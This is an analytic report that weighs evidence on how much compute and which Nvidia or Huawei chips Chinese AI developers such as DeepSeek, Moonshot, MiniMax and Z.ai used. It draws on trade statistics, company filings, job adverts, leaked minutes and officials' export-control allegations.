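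C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the documents name. Chips are easy to miss in the universities' purchases because the sellers bundled them into contracts worth millions of dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that some shipping records lacked weights or freight costs or gave suspiciously round values. The shipments also included AD102 chips, which Nvidia uses in gaming cards, so even a list of named chips mixes very different products.

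Official customs codes are broader still. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses code 854231 as a stand-in for AI chips, but the code covers all processors and controllers. World imports under it came to $304 billion in 2023, about five times Nvidia's total revenue that year. Servers have a separate code, 847180, which also includes machines without AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported that Taiwan's exports of "computer systems" to Malaysia rose sharply in December 2023, shortly after the United States tightened its controls. The category cannot show how many of those systems held H100s, or whether buyers wanted them for Malaysian data centres.

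Re-exports create the opposite problem, because trade statistics can count the same chip each time it crosses a border. A chip made in Taiwan may go to Vietnam for testing, return, and then go to Malaysia inside a server before anyone diverts it. Smugglers also use false descriptions. In October 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport that the shipper had declared as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Officials linked them to 72 servers seized there in June. The shipper had declared those as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026).

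Those seizures also show why the number of chips can't be worked out from the number of servers alone. The October servers were worth about $410,000 each and the June ones about $180,000, so they must have differed in their chips, their other contents or how officials valued them. A server may hold four GPUs or eight, and a GB300 rack holds 72. Buyers sometimes order the non-Nvidia parts separately, as Megaspeed's Thai unit did when it bought $22 million of them for 85 racks.

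Serial numbers avoid most of these problems. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (November 2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reported that the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte then used serial numbers to trace one rack of 72 GB300 chips to a Malaysian customer, which had lawfully received it as a sample in late 2025. This is far better evidence than a gap in trade statistics, but it accounts for only about 180 H100-equivalents and does not show what they were used to compute.

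### From the national stock to one model

A national chip total is weak evidence about any single model. For example, the middle estimate for Kimi K3's pre-training is 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 35% utilisation, an H100 does about 3.5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 1.8 × 10^21 in 60 days, so the run would need about 12,000 H100s for that long.

| Possible source | Size in H100-equivalents | Share needed for the run |
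|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips, low estimate | 290,000 | 4% |
| Smuggled chips, median | 660,000 | 2% |
| Smuggled chips, high estimate | 1.6 million | 1% |
| Legally imported H20s | 220,000 | 6% |
| All chips in China, end of 2025 | 1.9 million | 0.6% |
| ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster | 82,000 | 15% |

Every source in the table could have supplied enough chips for Moonshot's run. Even if Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips were ten times too high, the smuggled stock would still be five times what the run needed. To rule out smuggled chips by counting them, an analyst would have to show that fewer than 12,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China, about a twenty-fourth of Epoch AI's low estimate. Even a very large stock would not confirm that Moonshot used smuggled chips, because Moonshot may not have had access to them. The size of the stock also cannot confirm or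 rule out DeepSeek's alleged use of smuggled Blackwells.

The table overstates how much of the stock could support such a run. Pre-training needs chips connected by one fast network, and one grey-market seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A buyer would need at least forty such orders to assemble 12,000 H100s. Diversion on the scale alleged in the Super Micro case would be more practical, because it could supply thousands of similar chips together.

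Epoch AI's chip mix for the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases implies about 80,000 allegedly diverted or missing Blackwells, the generation that DePue matched to K3. That is at least eight times DePue's best estimate for all five separately trained Blackwell models together, so counting only Blackwells does not help much.

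## What do company accounts and job adverts reveal?

National chip totals reveal little about any one developer, but a developer's accounts show what it spent. MiniMax and Z.ai both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to tell investors how much they paid for computing power. These figures are more trustworthy than claims in a launch post, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. But neither company had to identify the chips it rented.

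### Spending on research and on finished models

MiniMax spent $141 million on computing power for research and development in the year to September 2025, about three-fifths of its total research expenses. Z.ai spent $216 million on it in the year to June 2025, just over half of its total research expenses.

Neither company said how much of this went into the final training runs of its released models, so Denain and Wu estimated it. They took each model's training compute, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and worked out what renting the chips would have cost. They assumed that companies pay for computing power about a quarter before the resulting model comes out. They therefore compared MiniMax's spending with the models it released in 2025, and Z.ai's with its models from October 2024 to September 2025. The formula for each model was:

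cost = training FLOP ÷ (rated FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The division gives the number of GPU-hours. Denain and Wu assumed the companies rented H800s for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different prices and utilisation rates.

| | MiniMax | Z.ai | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 | 2024 |
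| Research compute | $141 million | $216 million | about $5 billion |
| Share spent on final runs | 22.6% | 12.3% | 9.6% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $32 million | $27 million | about $500 million |

The companies therefore spent most of the money on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. If Moonshot divides its budget similarly, it spent four to eight times as much on research computing as on its final training runs.

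MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. MiniMax did not publish enough information to calculate the model's training compute, so Denain and Wu estimated that it cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, with a median of $18 million. They considered this estimate reasonable partly because Hailuo brought in a third of MiniMax's revenue, but revenue is weak evidence of training cost. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, almost the same as Z.ai's. That figure is somewhat too low because the total still includes the research that led to Hailuo.

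The difference between the two companies may therefore not be real. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what has worked for others and run fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this expectation, but Z.ai's share does not.

### From dollars to FLOP

The same formula can be run backwards to estimate how much computing MiniMax's money bought:

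1. At $2 an hour, $141 million pays for 70.5 million GPU-hours. That is about 8,000 H800s running day and night for a year.
2. At 25% utilisation, an H800 does about 8.9 × 10^17 useful operations an hour.
3. Multiplying the two gives 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

This total is nearly three times the middle estimate for Kimi K3's pre-training, but it covers a year of research on text, speech and video models. It is very uncertain. It would be 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP at $3 an hour and 15% utilisation, and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at $1.50 an hour and 35% utilisation. MiniMax may also have rented other chips, with different speeds and prices.

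The rental price also affects the shares in the table. MiniMax's total spending is a reported figure, so its final runs would make up twice as large a share of it at $3 an hour as at $1.50.

The shares also measure spending, which can differ from the share of arithmetic done. Chips tend to do less useful work during experiments, because jobs fail and machines sit idle while engineers fix problems. If MiniMax's other work ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for 37% of the arithmetic but only 22.6% of the spending.

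Z.ai's total covers only fees paid to outside computing services, so it leaves out the computers the company owns or leases. The omission is probably small. In 2024 Z.ai recorded about $38 million of depreciation on all its property and equipment, including offices. Counting all of that as research computing would lower the share spent on final runs from 12.3% to about 10.5%.

### Which suppliers the companies name

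MiniMax had no training clusters of its own when it went public, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*. Its prospectus identifies its cloud suppliers only by letter. Five are Chinese, two are based in Singapore and one is incorporated in both countries. All the cloud suppliers that Z.ai listed are Chinese.

MiniMax's use of suppliers in Singapore suggests that it may have used chips outside China, but a supplier's address does not show where its chips are. Even if MiniMax did use chips abroad, they may have served customers rather than trained models, since it earned 73% of its 2025 revenue abroad.

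Hong Kong's listing rules require companies to disclose large continuing deals with major shareholders, so MiniMax had to name one supplier, Alibaba, which indirectly owns about 11% of the company. In August 2026 MiniMax's *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) reported how much the company had paid Alibaba for cloud services and how much it expected to need.

| Period | Paid to Alibaba | Old limit | New limit |
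|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10.0 million | | |
| 2025 | $75.9 million | | |
| First half of 2026 | $75.6 million | | |
| 2026, full year | | $115 million | $300 million |
| 2027 | | $125 million | $400 million |
| 2028 | | $135 million | $500 million |

MiniMax's payments to Alibaba cover training, serving customers and security, but MiniMax did not say how much went on each or name any chip or data centre. In 2025 the payments equalled 30% of its research expenses. If computing again made up about three-fifths of those expenses, Alibaba supplied at most half of MiniMax's research computing, and unnamed suppliers provided the rest.

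These accounts cannot confirm or refute DePue's finding that MiniMax started its M3 model on a B200 or B300. The upper end of DePue's best estimate is 600 such chips. Even at $5 an hour each, renting that many for three months would cost less than $7 million, which is under a tenth of what MiniMax paid Alibaba in the first half of 2026 and too little to spot in the totals.

Z.ai spreads its purchases across many suppliers. In the first half of 2025, its largest supplier accounted for 13.4% of purchases, and its five largest together accounted for about half. Even complete records from one supplier could therefore omit most of Z.ai's computing.

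### What the companies told investors about American law

The US Commerce Department added Z.ai and nine of its subsidiaries to the entity list in January 2025. Z.ai told investors that the listing had not materially harmed it, because between 2022 and June 2025 it had not relied on any item covered by US export rules. Those rules cover Nvidia's advanced chips, and DePue found a Hopper pattern in Z.ai's newest readable model.

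Both claims could be true. Z.ai may have rented Nvidia chips from a cloud company without counting that as relying on them, or it may have started the model after June 2025. The statement does not rule out the use of American chips, though an investor could easily read it that way.

In March 2026 Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said the company was speeding up its use of Chinese chips to meet a rise in demand since February, according to Reuters' *Zhipu Accelerates Pivot to Chinese Chips Amid that Nation's AI Boom* (2026). A sudden rise in demand suggests Z.ai needed the chips mostly for inference, so the remark is weak evidence about training.

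MiniMax told investors that it had developed its products without directly using any material American technology. It also warned that export controls could make it harder for its suppliers in China to obtain hardware. A company that rents all its computing hardware can make both statements, because its suppliers have to obtain the chips.

Another American rule, which restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies, led MiniMax to reveal something about its training compute. Davis Polk's *Final Outbound Investment Rule Released* explains that the rule prohibits some investments and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others. Which requirement applies depends partly on training compute. The rule generally prohibits investment in a company developing a model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and requires notification above 10^23.

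MiniMax told investors that buying its shares would probably require notification but would not be prohibited, given how much computing power it used and what its models were for. This implies that it had not trained any model with more than 10^25 FLOP by late 2025.

That limit helps narrow the cost estimates for Hailuo 02. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, the median estimate of $18 million corresponds to 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. The upper estimate of $51 million corresponds to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so it is probably too high unless MiniMax paid much more per hour or used its chips inefficiently. But MiniMax's statement was a cautious legal opinion that no outsider has checked, and it predates M3.

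Investors may soon get more documents of this kind. Z.ai plans to raise 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) by also listing in Shanghai, and MiniMax is considering listing there too, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026).

### What 1,604 job adverts show

Companies also have to tell recruits which hardware and software they will work with. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) examined adverts from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba in June 2026.

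In one advert, ByteDance sought an engineer to speed up the software that runs its models, with experience in CUDA and TensorRT-LLM, a software library for running language models on Nvidia chips. This is strong evidence that ByteDance still uses Nvidia chips for inference. It does not show which ones, because CUDA runs on a lawfully sold H20 or a gaming card as well as on a B200.

Another advert, from ByteDance's model team, Seed, gave priority to people who had worked with Huawei's Ascend chips or chips from Cambricon, another Chinese maker. It mentioned training as well as inference. ByteDance is therefore at least exploring training on Chinese chips, but an advert can't show how many chips it has or whether the work succeeds. Z.ai's advertised success with domestic chips was on a small scale. The image model has 16 billion parameters, which Wu and colleagues think is a tenth to a hundredth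 the size of Z.ai's largest models.

The adverts also suggest that start-ups want to own more of their computing. Moonshot was recruiting people to buy cloud capacity and combine it with its own data centres. DeepSeek advertised a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia, the region where a US official had alleged that it kept Blackwell chips. MiniMax wanted help building its own data centres, months after telling investors that it had no training clusters. If it builds them, its cloud bills will no longer cover all its computing, and Epoch AI's method will become harder to apply.

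Wu and colleagues found no adverts that mentioned renting computing power abroad. This is poor evidence that the companies don't do it, because the Financial Times had reported that two companies in the sample, Alibaba and ByteDance, were training models in South-East Asia.

There are several likely reasons. The owner of a rented data centre employs the technicians who maintain the machines. The tenant's engineers can log in from Beijing, and they need the same skills wherever the chips are. A few managers can negotiate a lease without hiring anyone. The study lists ByteDance and Alibaba under their model teams, Seed and Qwen, so it may have missed adverts from other divisions that arrange computing power. A company worried about American rules would also be unlikely to mention a foreign cluster on its recruitment page.

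### How many chips does each developer use?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tries to answer this question directly, but only for American developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI). It estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 2.2 million. That is close to the middle estimate of 1.9 million for all advanced chips in China at the time.

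The estimates rely on information that Chinese developers seldom provide. OpenAI has disclosed that the electrical power of its computers grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI could only narrow its estimate for Google DeepMind to between 1.0 and 2.5 million, because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other uses. Alibaba and ByteDance would be hard to estimate for the same reason, since both use computing power for much more than training models.

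MiniMax's and Z.ai's spending gives a rough estimate of how many GPUs they used for research. At $2 per GPU-hour, MiniMax rented the equivalent of about 8,000 H800s on average, and Z.ai about 12,000. The same calculation gives about 285,000 GPUs for OpenAI in 2024. The explorer puts OpenAI's total, including GPUs that served customers, at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the start of that year and 386,000 at the end. Two dollars is therefore probably too low a price for OpenAI, but the estimate is of the right order of magnitude.

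These figures are uncertain, but the gap between the companies is large. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). These two start-ups are a poor guide to Alibaba or ByteDance, which have far more money.

The calculation also can't be repeated for the other six developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot, ByteDance and Ant have not sold shares to the public, so they do not have to publish accounts like these. Alibaba and Meituan do publish accounts, but their research expenses also cover online shopping, food delivery and other businesses.

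## How have allegations about DeepSeek and Moonshot held up?

DeepSeek and Moonshot publish no accounts, so much of what outsiders believe about their chips comes from officials, unnamed sources and one leaked meeting. Nearly all of these claims were made before November 2026, when DePue published the study of chip patterns in the weights of DeepSeek's V4 models and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Some of the claims can therefore be checked against evidence that nobody had at the time.

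### DeepSeek V4, from November 2025 to July 2026

In November 2025, the Financial Times cited people with knowledge of the matter in reporting that DeepSeek trains in China and owns a pre-ban Nvidia cluster. The Irish Times also ran the report, which did not say that this cluster was doing all the training and did not mention V4.

The amount of compute needed to pre-train DeepSeek's V4-Pro could not show whether the company had newer chips, because older chips could have supplied it. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had built a supercomputer with about 10,000 A100s, according to 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). At 35% utilisation, those chips could have done the pre-training in about three and a half months. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 would have needed about five months.

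In December 2025 The Information, citing six people with knowledge of the matter, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. The sources said buyers sent the chips to data centres in countries where the sale was legal, then took the servers apart and brought them into China in pieces. The servers left only after passing an inspection, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). The smugglers reportedly preferred eight-GPU servers to 72-GPU GB200 racks because the smaller machines were easier to move.

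Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had seen no substantiation of such "phantom datacenters" and had received no tips about them, and it called the idea "far-fetched" (*Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*). Nvidia has a commercial interest in playing down smuggling, since evidence of it could lead to tighter controls. Its denial is also weak, because a lack of tips doesn't show that nothing happened.

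In February 2026, the US official said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, which were "likely" in its data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). Reuters described this as the US government confirming the earlier report, but the official would not say how the government knew. It may have had its own intelligence, or it may have heard from the same people as The Information, in which case the official's claim is not independent confirmation.

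The official also spoke during an argument in Washington over whether to let China buy H200s. Two former White House officials immediately used the claim. Chris McGuire said it showed the danger of exporting any AI chips to China, and Saif Khan said it showed how badly Chinese companies needed the H200. The argument may have given someone a reason to want the claim published that week, but that doesn't make the claim false.

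The official also said the US government expected DeepSeek to remove the technical signs that it had used American chips. DePue later found Blackwell patterns in both V4 models, so DeepSeek either did not try to remove every trace or overlooked this one.

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. It had already adapted the model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to the Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026). Hangzhou is DeepSeek's home city and has reason to celebrate a break from Nvidia, but the adaptation it described was for inference. Huawei said its chips had also played a role in training. Quartz (2026) pointed out that nobody outside the companies knew how large that role was. Huawei had engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters, so it was in a position to know, but it also wants to sell Ascend chips for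 training.

DeepSeek had apparently tried to train on Huawei chips before. Reports in August 2025 said that Ascend servers could not handle the training of a planned model called R2 and that DeepSeek had gone back to Nvidia. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr, as translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, later reported a serious training failure in mid-2025 and partly blamed V4's delay on moving the training software from Nvidia to Ascend. ChinaTalk concluded that DeepSeek had still trained V4 on Nvidia chips, but thought the company was limited to old Hoppers. DePue's results support the conclusion about Nvidia but contradict the one about Hoppers.

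### The leaked investor meeting

In July 2026, notes and a transcript of a four-hour meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors spread online. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed that the minutes were genuine when Zhang reported on them for the business outlet Yicai in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Bloomberg could not verify the transcript either. But *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that DeepSeek had suspended its next funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. The meeting therefore almost certainly took place, though the transcript could be broadly genuine and still contain wrong numbers.

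Liang reportedly said Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 accelerators, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips. Larger internet companies had received more. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said those companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

Liang's remark is the closest thing to an admission in the dispute. He would know the facts, and the remark could get his company into trouble, which makes it more believable. But investors were worried about whether DeepSeek could get enough chips, so he had a reason to sound well supplied. In the quoted words, Liang also doesn't identify the chips, the rules they failed to comply with or the models DeepSeek used them for.

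### Why four to one suits inference better than pre-training

How many Huawei chips it takes to match one Nvidia chip depends on the task. To generate a token, a chip must read the active weights from memory but does little arithmetic with each one, so memory speed usually matters most. In pre-training, a chip can use each weight it reads for thousands of tokens at once, so arithmetic speed matters much more, as does the network that synchronizes the chips.

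The table combines specifications collected by Epoch AI with estimates by Cunningham. Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR has slower memory and suits prefill, and the 950DT has faster memory.

| What is compared | Ascend 950s needed to match one B300 or GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory speed, 950DT | 2 |
| Measured or modelled inference, 950DT | about 3 |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 4.5 to 5 |
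| Memory speed, 950PR | 5 |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 6.75 |
| Pre-training | 8 to 10 |

Cunningham considers a four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference, though he thinks it slightly understates the 950DT's performance. But Epoch AI did not expect the 950DT until the last quarter of 2026, while the 950PR was in mass production early that year. If DeepSeek's chips were 950PRs, the ratio somewhat overstated their performance, even for generating text.

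Either way, 16,000 Ascends could serve DeepSeek's paying customers and still do much of the post-training, where most of the work is generating answers. Cunningham estimates that the chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model. Demand from paying customers was perhaps 3 to 10 trillion.

For pre-training, Cunningham's ratio of eight or ten to one would make the same 16,000 chips equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. Yet Liang apparently applied four to one to training as well. Hacker News' *DeepSeek pause fundraise after comments on compute gap to US leaked* quotes a translated passage in which he says that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Huawei chips. By Cunningham's ratio, it would take 400,000 to 500,000 Huawei chips.

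Cunningham's ratio is uncertain too. The difference in 16-bit arithmetic accounts for a factor of about five, and the rest comes from assuming that Huawei clusters lose more time to communication and failures. Nvidia clusters can also run well below their rated speed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% utilisation for pre-training on B300s, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. If one developer got 21% from Nvidia chips and another got the 30% that Huawei has reported for a well-tuned run, the factor of five would shrink to about 3.5. So four to one is possible in pre-training, but only with an inefficient Nvidia cluster or an unusually efficient Huawei one.

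Whatever the right ratio is, DeepSeek almost certainly did not pre-train V4 on these 16,000 chips. When it released the model, DeepSeek said it was short of high-end computing power and expected the shortage to ease once Huawei shipped Ascend 950 systems in volume in the second half of 2026, which was after V4's pre-training had ended.

### What later evidence did to the V4 claims

| Claim | Source and access | Possible motive | What it concerns | Later evidence |
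|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trains in China (November 2025) | People with knowledge of the matter | Unknown | Place | Fits the US official's account, but no physical evidence |
| It has a large stock of older Nvidia chips (November 2025) | People familiar with the matter | Unknown | Chip type, legality | Supported, but older chips cannot explain V4's Blackwell patterns |
| It uses several thousand smuggled Blackwells (December 2025) | Six people with knowledge of the matter | Unknown | Chip type, place, legality | Chip type supported, smuggling unconfirmed |
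| Its Blackwells are probably in Inner Mongolia (February 2026) | US official, possibly with intelligence | Dispute over H200 sales | Chip type, place | Chip type supported, place unconfirmed |
| It will remove the traces (February 2026) | Same official | Same | Concealment | Contradicted, at least in part |
| Huawei chips did some of the training (April 2026) | Huawei, which works with DeepSeek | Selling chips | Chip type, unspecified stage | Neither supported nor contradicted |
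| It can get noncompliant chips (July 2026) | Liang, in an unconfirmed transcript | Reassuring investors | Legality | Fits the Blackwell patterns, but not tied to V4 |

The claim about Blackwells has held up best. DePue's evidence comes from the weights, so it doesn't depend on the people who talked to journalists. It also fits the claim of "several thousand" chips, since DePue's best estimates for the two V4 models add up to between 3,000 and 4,000, though the range around them is very wide.

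The smuggling claim remains plausible but unproven, and it fits V4-Flash better than V4-Pro. V4-Flash matches the B200 or B300, which come in the eight-GPU servers that smugglers reportedly preferred. V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300, which usually come in the large racks that smugglers reportedly avoided, although such racks do sometimes reach China. Gigabyte traced one to Shanghai. DeepSeek may instead have started V4-Pro on rented machines abroad, in which case the Financial Times' sources were wrong about that model or did not know.

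Little evidence has since emerged to support the Inner Mongolia claim. DeepSeek advertised a data-centre job in the region, which makes it more likely that the company has machines there but does not show which ones.

Most of the accounts are compatible if each describes only part of V4's development. DeepSeek could have run early experiments on its A100s and H800s, pre-trained the model on Blackwells in Inner Mongolia, and used Ascends to generate answers for reinforcement learning. The Financial Times, The Information, the US official and Huawei would then each have been partly right. Post-training on Ascends is feasible. *SLAI T-Rex* reports post-training experiments with V4-Flash on Huawei's older 910C, so DeepSeek would not have needed to wait for the 950. But nobody has published evidence that DeepSeek divided the work this way.

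If DePue is right, the weights rule out the possibility that DeepSeek developed V4 entirely on its old stock of chips or entirely on Huawei chips.

### The 50,000 Hoppers of 2025

An earlier dispute concerned how many advanced Nvidia chips DeepSeek had. In January 2025, as DeepSeek's R1 model unsettled investors, the chief executive of Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data, said DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000, but it counted all Hopper chips, including the H800s and H20s that Nvidia had lawfully sold to China. The H100 claim appealed to people who doubted that DeepSeek could have trained V3 for under $6 million. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts called DeepSeek's account exaggerated or false.

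Others thought 50,000 was far too high. *DeepSeek interview* (2025), an anonymous text posted online that month, said the company had 10,000 A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s, took compliance seriously, and had bought no prohibited chips. The text gives no way to check these claims, and Liang's reported remark about noncompliant chips suggests that what it said about compliance, at least, is no longer true.

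The leaked minutes support the lower figure. According to Zhang's account of them, DeepSeek had computing resources equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series GPUs in July 2026, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. If so, it had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 before then. That is consistent with the anonymous text's figures, which come to about 6,000 H100-equivalents, but not with a stock of 50,000 H100s.

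But the minutes are unconfirmed, and "H-series" is vague because it could include the much slower H20. The figure may also leave out rented machines or High-Flyer's chips. An omission like this may be needed to reconcile the minutes with the reports about V4, because 3,000 Blackwells would be about 7,000 H100-equivalents, and adding them to the older chips would already exceed 10,000.

No public record has confirmed that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, and the figure now looks too high as a count of the chips it owned in early 2025. The figure also matters less than people thought at the time, because DeepSeek could have owned 50,000 Hoppers and still trained V3 on 2,048 of them, as it reported. The more recent Blackwell findings do not support the claim either, because they concern different chips that DeepSeek would have obtained later.

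### Kratsios's statement on Kimi K3

The public case against Moonshot began on 22 July 2026, six days after K3's launch, when Michael Kratsios wrote on X that the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He also wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers containing GB300s and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models".

Kratsios's wording was more careful than most accounts of it. He said that Moonshot had acquired servers, without saying where they were, and separately that it had accessed chips in Thailand, which could mean renting them. He said only that training was the likely purpose, not that the chips had trained K3.

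News coverage soon dropped these distinctions. AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, a Reuters story, merged the two claims by reporting that Moonshot had acquired the servers and used them in Thailand. The Thai newspaper Thairath also left out "likely". A website that reposted The Next Web's article stated the claim as fact in its headline, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

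The difference between acquiring and accessing chips matters legally. BIS's guidance required a Chinese-owned company to get a licence to buy GB300s abroad, but renting them was still widely thought lawful in July 2026. The Next Web nevertheless reported both as breaches of US export rules.

Kratsios may well have seen intelligence, licence files or reports from companies. The claim was also politically useful to him, because the administration was considering sanctions against Moonshot. Without the underlying evidence, outsiders cannot tell how much of his statement came from documents and how much he inferred, though the word "likely" suggests that he inferred the part about training.

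The replies did little to settle the matter. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, and the Thai government appears to have made no public reply. The Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded". In a longer reply five days later, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the distillation accusations lacked "any actual evidence". It did not mention chips or Thailand, but this means little because the reporter had asked only about distillation.

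### What later evidence did to the K3 claims

| Claim by Kratsios | What it concerns | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot acquired GB300 servers | Chip type, legality | Chip type supported, purchase unconfirmed |
| Moonshot accessed GB300s in Thailand | Chip type, place | Chip type supported, place unconfirmed |
| It probably used them to train models | Stage | Supported for the start of K3's training |
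| Moonshot distilled Fable for K3 | Other models' outputs | Neither supported nor contradicted |

Kratsios named the GB300 nearly four months before DePue published the fingerprint results, which matched K3 to the GB200 or GB300. A match to a Hopper chip, or even a B300, would have counted against him. The result suggests that he had real information about Moonshot's hardware, which makes the claim about Thailand somewhat more believable, though the match is not evidence of where the chips were.

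The disputed records of B300 servers in Qingyang concern a different chip and a later rental, so they do not fill this gap. If genuine, they would show only that Moonshot had more than one source of Blackwells.

According to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026), Kratsios published no evidence for the distillation claim, and AI researchers disagreed over whether Moonshot would have had time to use Fable. China's commerce ministry also pointed to the short gap between American and Chinese releases. That gap is a fairly strong argument against the use of Fable in pre-training, which takes months and needs its data early. It is a much weaker argument against its use in post-training, where a developer can add new examples in the last weeks before a launch. If Moonshot did use Fable's answers, it probably used them late in K3's development.

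Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform to distil American models and could switch quickly between ways of reaching them, Quartz reported. Anthropic had similarly complained in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fake accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic can see its own traffic, so it was well placed to know, though it also competes with all three companies. The complaint makes the later accusation more plausible, but it came five months before K3 and cannot show that Moonshot used Fable.

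As with V4, the accounts of Moonshot's hardware may describe different stages. Moonshot could have pre-trained K3 on GB300s in Thailand, run reinforcement learning on Hoppers from Alibaba's cluster, and then served customers on H20s in China. In that case, both Kratsios's claim about Thailand and the reports that Moonshot combined capacity from Chinese cloud providers would be right. But the GB300s used for pre-training could equally have been in China, with the chips in Thailand used for something else. If the pre-training chips were in Thailand, Moonshot might only have rented them in a way that most lawyers then considered legal, but if they were in China, somebody had almost certainly broken American export law to get them there.

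## Can a model's performance show how much compute it took?

Test scores don't reliably show how much compute a model took, because models that took nearly the same compute can score very differently, and a model can outscore one that took four times as much. People often infer compute from scores anyway, since scores are public and hardware records are not. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, for example, one set of test results had it beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding. Axios based its headline the next day, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), on those results, but they don't show that K3 took as much compute as the American models.

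### Why the shortcut once worked

For most of the past decade, the developers with the most compute had the best models. Language models then had similar designs, were trained on similar web text and received little post-training, so they differed mainly in compute.

The relationship between compute and scores is only stable while training methods stay the same. Roughly speaking, a score depends on effective compute:

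effective compute = training FLOP × efficiency

Even a perfect test of a model's performance could reveal only the product of its training compute and its efficiency, meaning how much improvement the developer gets from each operation compared with a reference model. If K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as K2, as Moonshot AI claims, and K3's pre-training took 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, an analyst who used K2 as the reference would infer 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP from K3's scores and might look for chips that don't exist.

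Errors in estimating compute from performance can be larger when one developer follows another. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and guesses that OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, took ten times as much. R1 came close to o1 on some tests, but DeepSeek had the advantage of knowing that the approach worked.

### Models that break the pattern

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines nine tests of useful work into an Intelligence Index. The table lists each model's score on the index and its pre-training compute, calculated from active parameters and training tokens.

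| Model | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, April preview | 2.5 × 10^24 | 40 |
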